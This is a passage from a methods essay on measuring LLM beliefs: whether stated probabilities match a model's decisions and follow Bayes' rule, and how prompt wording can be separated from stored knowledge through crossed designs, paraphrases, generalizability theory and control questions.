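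When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. A model might put the risk at 40% and still choose not to help. Written reasoning reduced the share to 5–8% in three of the larger models, but the smaller models still made many mistakes.

The researchers had also asked for the probability in a separate conversation that mentioned no decision or costs. Mentioning the costs changed the reported probability by 10 to 27 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. The costs have no bearing on whether this student will drop out, so the shift is a framing artefact, similar to the effect of the charity bet on estimates of giraffe spots. It also violates the assumption that one latent belief underlies all the replies, because the belief itself depends on the question.

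The researchers then trained the models on the probabilities they had originally given, paired with the decisions that followed from them. Training for short answers reduced the shift in probability to between 2 and 12 points and reduced the number of decisions that contradicted the stated belief. Training with written calculations brought contradictions below 2% in three models, on the kinds of decision they were trained on.

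The improvement in decisions carried over to new subjects better than to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers left a whole type of presentation out of training, such as bets and trades, the short-answer models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43% of decisions. Three of the models trained on written calculations did worse on such decisions than before training. New subjects, by contrast, reduced the stability of the probabilities more than new presentations did.

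An interpretationist could say that training gave these models more coherent beliefs, since their reports now predict their decisions better. But their failures on unfamiliar presentations suggest that the models partly learned to handle particular wordings.

### Bets that contradict the report

Some larger models also act against their reported confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, then had them bet on the same events at prediction-market odds. The models bet on the side their reports favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often bet against their reports in a majority of cases.

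Most of the models could place a simpler bet correctly. When the market probability of heads was 25% for a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models staked the right amount on heads. Pal and colleagues conclude that inability to do the task doesn't explain the mismatch.

A fair coin can't expose the common mistake of betting on the likelier outcome instead of the undervalued one, though, because neither side is likelier. If a model thinks an event has a 30% chance and the market price implies 10%, it should bet that the event will happen. A model that simply backs the likelier outcome would bet against it.

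The market odds are also evidence, and the models gave their first estimates without them. But a model that lowers its estimate from 70% to 30% after seeing a market price of 20% should still bet that the event will happen, because its estimate is still above the price. A partial move towards the market price can explain a smaller bet, but not a bet in the opposite direction.

The same study gave models a search tool and told them to use it only when unsure of an answer. Most used it somewhat more often when their reported confidence was low, but some models and measures showed almost no relationship. When a user challenged their answers, the models were only moderately more willing to change low-confidence answers than high-confidence ones. Asking the open-weight models to add a confidence rating to their first answer made their later behaviour fit their confidence better, so asking for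 a belief can itself change how a model acts.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. Their measures of confidence may not capture what the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence. The confidence they calculated from token probabilities was less well calibrated than verbalized confidence, with an average calibration error of 0.43 compared with 0.13.

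These findings don't directly contradict Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues tested older models and judged each bet against the rational choice. Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each decision have its own threshold, so a model that always requires better odds than it should can still score well. The strongest model they examined followed the stated thresholds closely, but researchers would have to run Pal and colleagues' tests on it to find out whether the gap between confidence and action has closed.

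In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models that don't reason first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models with useful confidence ratings mostly kept answering when a high penalty for errors made abstaining the better choice. The two results are compatible if models abstain on the answers they rate lowest, but do so far too rarely.

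### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a model has one coherent set of beliefs, new evidence should change them as Bayes' rule requires. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from the rule. Models updated almost exactly as they should when given evidence in some ways, but seemed to use a learned shortcut when given it in others.

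The shortcuts often gave better results on the task than the exact calculation. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. For example, suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that a patient is ill and estimates that a positive test is nine times as likely in ill people as in healthy ones. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 90%. If the true ratio is three, the right answer is 75%. A model that answers 80% is inconsistent with its own estimates but closer to the truth. Its answer may draw on information that its stated estimate about the test left out.

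A model's probabilities can also fit together better when it gives them all in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules within a single conversation. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that replies agree better when they share reasoning. However, consistency within one conversation is weaker evidence of a coherent belief, because a model that has already given three outcomes a total of 80% can read those figures and give the fourth 20%.

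More capable models seem to be more coherent by several measures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that, among models without instruction tuning, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. But Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, and that calibration was only weakly related to consistency.

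### Beyond a single yes-or-no decision

Smolin and Wilder's method represents a belief with one number because each of their questions has only two possible answers. Representing a belief about the length of George III's reign takes more numbers, because a model can divide its confidence among several lengths. Opinions are even harder to represent this way, since there may be no fact for the model to be more or less confident about.

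The 16 prompts also vary the decision more than they vary the kind of task instruction that the earlier experiments studied. All of them ask the model to reason first, and none tells it to guess. A capable model's answers might be less consistent if it had to answer some questions immediately and could reason through others.

Each test also ends after one reply, whereas a model working as an agent makes a long series of decisions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about hidden information in games followed Bayes' rule less closely as play went on. In the early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal states followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs they stated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

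A model's beliefs can drift even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Repeating an answer adds no evidence, so the probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction, but at first they did. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time to count as beliefs, but suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

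## How should a study separate the effect of wording from stored knowledge?

Many of the experiments so far changed several things at once. For example, Canedo's strict prompt also required a different layout, and Kim and Kang's "best guess" instruction asked for a short answer. A study can separate these effects by asking every question under every instruction (a *crossed* design), in several wordings and many times.

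Suppose the study has 200 questions about lengths of time, such as reigns, which a model can either remember or work out from two dates. It uses four instructions with five wordings each:

| Instruction | Two of its five wordings |
|---|---|
| Recall | "Recall the answer." "Answer from memory." |
| Guess | "Guess the answer." "Give your best guess." |
| Calculate | "Calculate the answer." "Work it out." |
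| First response | "Give the first answer that comes to mind." "Say whatever answer occurs to you first." |

The model answers each wording of each question ten times, which makes $200 \times 4 \times 5 \times 10 = 40{,}000$ replies. Its stored knowledge is the same for all of them. The researcher doesn't need a split ballot, because one model can answer every version.

Each reply needs a new conversation. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models two points on a curve, told them what type of curve it was, and asked for its height at other places. In one version, the model answered about each place in a separate conversation. In the other, it gave all the heights in one reply. If $D$ is the given information and $y_j$ is the answer about place $x_j$, the probability of a set of answers is

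$$\prod_j P(y_j \mid x_j, D) \quad \text{(separate)}, \qquad \prod_j P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, \mathbf{x}, D) \quad \text{(joint)}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole list of places. In a joint reply, each answer depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect the rest. Across six models, the joint answers were less often compatible with the two given points and the stated type of curve, even though they formed coherent curves. In a study of reigns, a model that had just written down George III's dates could use them for the next question, and the researcher would no longer be measuring what a single instruction brings out.

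### Why one wording per instruction isn't enough

If a study compared only "Give your best guess" with "Recall the answer", a difference in scores could come from the idea of guessing, the word "best", or the length of the sentence. More questions or samples wouldn't separate these causes, because every "guess" prompt would use the same sentence.

Early studies showed how large such effects could be. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, colons and spaces. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though the median difference across tasks and models was 7.5 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of rewritten instructions.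 Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. A researcher can't correct for such an effect by learning which word is better, because that depends on the model.

Newer models still react to wording, though paraphrases often matter less than other changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while the worst change to individual words, such as adding typos, lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points from the worst paraphrase and 9.3 from the worst word change. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer than a person would.

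Some tasks are more sensitive to wording. On *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel models' outputs are, the most affected model was Mistral Large 4. It scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases, so a study that used only the original wording would have recorded the model's lowest score.

Scoring can also create an apparent wording effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models science questions in 12 formats and first scored them by which option they gave the highest probability. Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across formats. When another model judged the correctness of written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The second method changed both the scoring and the output being measured, from the probabilities of option labels to written answers, so the drop doesn't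 show that the probabilities are stable.

Answers to individual questions can also change while the average stays stable. In the same study, people checked Gemma 2's written answers to 50 of the science questions. For 14% of those questions, the model was right in some formats and wrong in others. Gains on some questions evidently offset losses on others. These changes may be harmless for ranking models, but they matter to a researcher testing whether a model has stored a particular fact.

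Repeating one prompt can't reveal any of this. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from the same data, and two similar prompts produced different selections even when each prompt gave nearly the same selection every time. (The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the study allows that part of the change may have been a reasonable response to a different request.)

### Choosing the wordings

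The most direct way to isolate the effect of an instruction is to keep the rest of the prompt identical. Kim and colleagues asked models whether one sentence implies another, using four prompts that differed only in a one-sentence "frame instruction". The label changed at least once across the four prompts for 57% of sentence pairs in SmolLM2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 24% in Qwen3-4B.

Those rates need a baseline, because four paraphrases of the *neutral* instruction would also have changed some labels. Only the excess over that baseline would be due to the focus. The neutral instruction also differs from the others in more than focus, since it names all three relations and starts with "Determine whether" instead of "Focus on whether".

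The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that the prompt's focus had an effect. Models usually found more of the pairs with a given relation when the prompt drew attention to that relation. The average increase was 18 points in SmolLM2, 15 in Mistral and 8 in Qwen. But a model can also find more of these pairs by giving every pair that label. When the prompt focused on implication, SmolLM2 found 99% of the true implications, but its overall accuracy fell from 48% to 38%.

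Kim and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. When models checked claims against evidence, telling Mistral to look for refutation raised the share of false claims it rejected from 11% to 30%, but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 71% to 38%. On questions that required combining two facts, changing how the task was presented had smaller, less consistent effects. An instruction's effect on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on another.

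In the study of reigns, the researcher can put each key word into the same sentences where grammar allows, such as "Recall the answer", "Guess the answer" and "Calculate the answer". The researcher should also try synonyms for each key word, in case one word has an unusual effect.

Researchers also have to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Mizrahi and colleagues had a model write theirs, and human checkers rejected 10% for one group of tasks and about 16% for another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two other models to judge whether each rewritten question kept the original meaning and constraints, was in natural English and differed substantially from the original. The study dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected, which left 262 of 285, and found no reliable change in four models' answers.

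Researchers also need to check that each wording conveys the intended task instruction. "Give your best estimate" might read as a request to guess or to calculate. Researchers could show each wording to judges who don't know which instruction it belongs to, and keep only the wordings that the judges match to the correct instruction.

### How many wordings and samples?

A study can use *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, to decide how to divide the replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to language models. It splits the variation in scores into parts and calculates how much each part shrinks with averaging.

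Suppose the researcher scores each reply by its accuracy, and the scores have these invented variances:

| Source of variation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 4 | The model does better on some questions than on others |
| Item by instruction | 1 | An instruction helps some questions more than others |
| Item by paraphrase | 0.5 | A particular wording helps some questions more than others |
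| Sampling | 0.5 | Replies to an identical prompt differ |

With $A$ instructions, $P$ paraphrases of each and $R$ samples per paraphrase, the reliability of a question's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{instruction}}}{A} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}}}{AP} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{APR}}$$

where the middle two variances are the "item by" ones in the table. Reliability is roughly the correlation to expect between these averages and those from a repeat of the study with new instructions, wordings and samples. One reply to one prompt gives

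$$\frac{4}{4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

and the full design gives

$$\frac{4}{4 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{0.5}{20} + \frac{0.5}{200}} = \frac{4}{4.2775} \approx 0.94$$

Low reliability also limits the correlations the researcher can observe. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, the highest correlation the researcher could observe between a model's accuracy on facts and how often those facts appear online would be about 0.82 with one reply and 0.97 with the full design.

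The full design uses 200 replies per question, but that isn't the main reason it does better. The last column below gives the reliability of a different quantity, the change in a question's score between two instructions.

| Design | Replies per question | Reliability of the average | Reliability of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 1 sample | 1 | 0.67 | – |
| One prompt, 200 samples | 200 | 0.73 | – |
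| Four instructions, 1 wording each, 50 samples | 200 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Four instructions, 5 wordings each, 10 samples | 200 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Taking two hundred samples of one prompt removes almost all the sampling noise but none of the variation due to the instruction or its wording. Using several wordings of each instruction makes the average only slightly more accurate, but it greatly improves the accuracy of the measured change between instructions, which is what a study of instructions is about. The true changes have a variance of $2 \times 1 = 2$, and the error variance falls from $2 \times (0.5 + 0.01) = 1.02$ with one wording of each instruction to $2 \times (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.22$ with five.

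Paraphrases also matter for the average effect of an instruction across all questions. If a wording typically raises or lowers the score on every question by 3 points, comparing one wording of "guess" with one of "recall" has an error of about $\sqrt{2} \times 3 \approx 4.2$ points from wording alone, whether the study has 200 questions or 20,000. Using five wordings of each reduces this error to about 1.9 points. In Messing's simulation of models that judge other models' replies, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around a slightly wrong value.

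The share of variation that comes from prompts or repeated sampling differs greatly between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, while repeated sampling accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. But the ten prompts included both small rewordings and different instructions, such as playing a creative character, so the 36% combines the effect of rewording with the effect of changing the instructions, which a crossed design would separate. On reasoning tests, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only about 1% of the variation to differences between whole runs, though about a quarter remained unexplained.

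A researcher should therefore run a small pilot and put its variances into the formula. If the replies to each prompt are nearly identical, two or three samples may be enough, and the researcher can test more wordings or questions instead.

### Why averaging can hide a task change

The reliability of 0.94 was calculated by treating differences between instructions as noise. That makes sense if the researcher wants one score for how well the model handles a question, however someone asks it, but less sense if "calculate" and "recall" are different tasks.

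In the invented replies about George III's reign, the share of correct answers ranged from 30% when the model was asked for the first number that came to mind to 92% when it was asked to work out the answer. The average over the four instructions is 57.5%. A fact that the model can't work out from anything else, and gets right 57.5% of the time under every instruction, would have the same average. Only the separate figures for each instruction show that the model can nearly always work out the answer about George III but not the other fact.

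The alternative is to analyse each instruction separately. The item-by-instruction variance then stops being error and becomes part of the true score, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains for essay scores based on a single fixed topic. For "guess" alone, with five wordings and ten samples, the reliability would be

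$$\frac{4 + 1}{4 + 1 + \frac{0.5}{5} + \frac{0.5}{50}} \approx 0.98$$

This figure is higher than 0.94 but supports a narrower claim, because it describes only how the model answers when told to guess. The study should average results over the paraphrases, since they ask for the same thing, and report results for each of the four instructions separately.

### Questions with known amounts of knowledge

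To interpret the results, the researcher needs some questions for which the model's knowledge is already clear. The 200 questions could include three groups:

- **100 real lengths of time that the model has encoded.** Each has passed an encoding test with the same pass mark as in the main study.
- **50 invented people without dates.** For example, "For how many full years did Queen Odrisa II of Velmark reign?"
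- **50 invented people with dates.** The prompt adds that Odrisa came to the throne on 12 March 1604 and died on 3 January 1651, so the answer is 46.

The model has no stored knowledge of the invented monarchs in the second group, so its replies show what each instruction produces without knowledge. Under the "recall" instruction, it should abstain. If it gives a number anyway, it is guessing despite the instruction, and some of its correct answers about real monarchs may also be guesses. The numbers also help estimate how often a guess would be correct by luck. If the model says 59 in 3% of its answers about invented monarchs with long reigns, luck can't explain why it says 59 in 60% of its answers about George III.

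The third group tests arithmetic without memory. If the model answers these questions correctly under every instruction but gets the real reigns right only when told to "calculate", the instruction probably helps it recall the dates rather than subtract them.

These controls are easier for the model than process dissociation, because it never has to avoid an answer it knows. But the researcher has to check that the invented names don't belong to real people.

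### Controls for the rest of the prompt

Adding any sentence to a prompt may change the answer, so a fifth condition should contain an instruction of the same length that is unrelated to the question. Comparing this condition with a prompt that has no instruction shows whether even an unrelated instruction changes the answer.

Lei and Cooper included such a control. In one condition, they warned the model that many curves could fit the few points it had seen. In another, they warned it that details such as colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food. They sampled 50 sets of answers per condition and measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one without a warning. With separate questions, the warning about curves moved the distribution substantially, while the food warning moved it only slightly. The model therefore responded to the content of the warning and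 not just to its presence.

The relevant warning made the models' answers more varied, mainly where the points left the curve most uncertain. It added no information about the curve, since a careful respondent would already know that two points can't settle its shape. But it brought the spread of answers closer to the real uncertainty, so the reworded prompt was the better measurement in this case. Both warnings had less effect when the models gave all their answers in one reply, so a researcher who had asked only in that format could have concluded that the relevant warning hardly mattered.

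The published example of the relevant warning has 21 words and the food warning has 14, so the control isn't quite matched for length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a placeholder about as long as the instruction it was testing. The placeholder was a request to consider both groups in the problem and give a clear, properly formatted choice, but considering both groups could itself affect the judgement. For the study of reigns, a sentence about food with the same number of tokens as "Give your best guess" would avoid both problems.

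The response format should be the same in every condition, including whether the model may answer "unknown". Otherwise a "guess" prompt could reduce abstentions just because it doesn't mention that option. Messing gives an example of how much format can matter. Across four prompts for a multiple-choice test, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

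If the study uses multiple choice, it should randomize the order of the options and keep the style of their labels fixed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that models that answer questions about images scored about 6 points higher in accuracy when the options were labeled with capital letters instead of lower-case ones.

A study should vary the amount of reasoning separately from the wording, because the effect of "calculate" could come from the request or from the extra text that the model writes. Messing recommends treating direct and step-by-step answers as a separate factor in the design, not as paraphrases. The researcher can run all four instructions twice, once allowing only the final answer and once allowing written reasoning. If "guess" with written reasoning allowed does as well as "calculate", the written steps probably explain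 the benefit.

Finally, the researcher has to check whether the model followed the instruction. The number of thinking tokens shows whether it deliberated before its "first" answer, and any written steps show whether it calculated when told to recall. These checks can't show that an answer was spontaneous, because the wording can act as a demand characteristic, a cue to the kind of answer the researcher expects. The main analysis should include replies that ignored the instruction, and a second analysis should leave them out. Leaving them out of the main analysis could make an instruction look good because only the easy questions remained, as happened when DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of thinking tokens at low effort.

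### Reading the results

A difference between instructions is hard to interpret until the researcher compares it with the differences between paraphrases of the same instruction. For example, *Automatic or Controlled?* measured how models' responses to a repeated word depended on the gap between repetitions, using three wordings of the task. The coefficient was between −0.04 and 0.01 for a base model and between −0.32 and −0.27 for its instruction-tuned version. The difference between the models is several times the spread across wordings, so wording is unlikely to explain it, though three wordings can't represent every way of giving the task.

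The table applies the same reasoning to the study of reigns.

| Result | Explanation it supports | Explanation it weakens or excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions differ no more than paraphrases of one instruction do | Sensitivity to wording, or chance | A large effect of the instruction itself |
| The irrelevant instruction shifts answers as much as "guess" does | Any added sentence has this effect | The meaning of "guess" matters |
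| "Guess" reduces abstentions, but the numbers given stay in the same proportions | A lower threshold for answering | "Guess" changes which answer the model finds |
| Guesses that replace abstentions are right far more often than chance, judging by the invented people | The model had relevant knowledge that it didn't report | Luck |
| "Calculate" helps with real reigns and with invented people whose dates are in the prompt | Better arithmetic | Better recall as the only cause |
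| "Calculate" helps with real reigns, but answers from supplied dates are already correct without it | Better recall of the dates | Better arithmetic as the main cause |
| "First response" gives the same few numbers for real and invented people | The model treats the request as free association | A vague memory of each reign |
| An encoded fact fails under every instruction and wording | Failed recall | Missing knowledge |
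| A fact fails the encoding test and gets the same spread of answers as invented people | Missing knowledge | Knowledge that these prompts can reach, but not knowledge that some other prompt could |
| The model thinks equally long under "first response" and "calculate" | The instruction didn't control the amount of thinking | A comparison of quick and deliberate answers |

A published study of this kind should report at least:

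- the exact model version, date, temperature and effort setting, and any system prompt
- the full text of every instruction and paraphrase, and how the researcher checked them
- the numbers of questions, wordings and samples, and whether each reply had a new conversation
- the scoring rules, with counts of abstentions and unusable replies under each instruction
- results for each instruction separately, with the range across its paraphrases
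- the estimated variances, so that others can plan their own studies
- results for the invented people, the encoded facts and the irrelevant instruction
- how often the model followed each instruction, and the number of thinking tokens it used.
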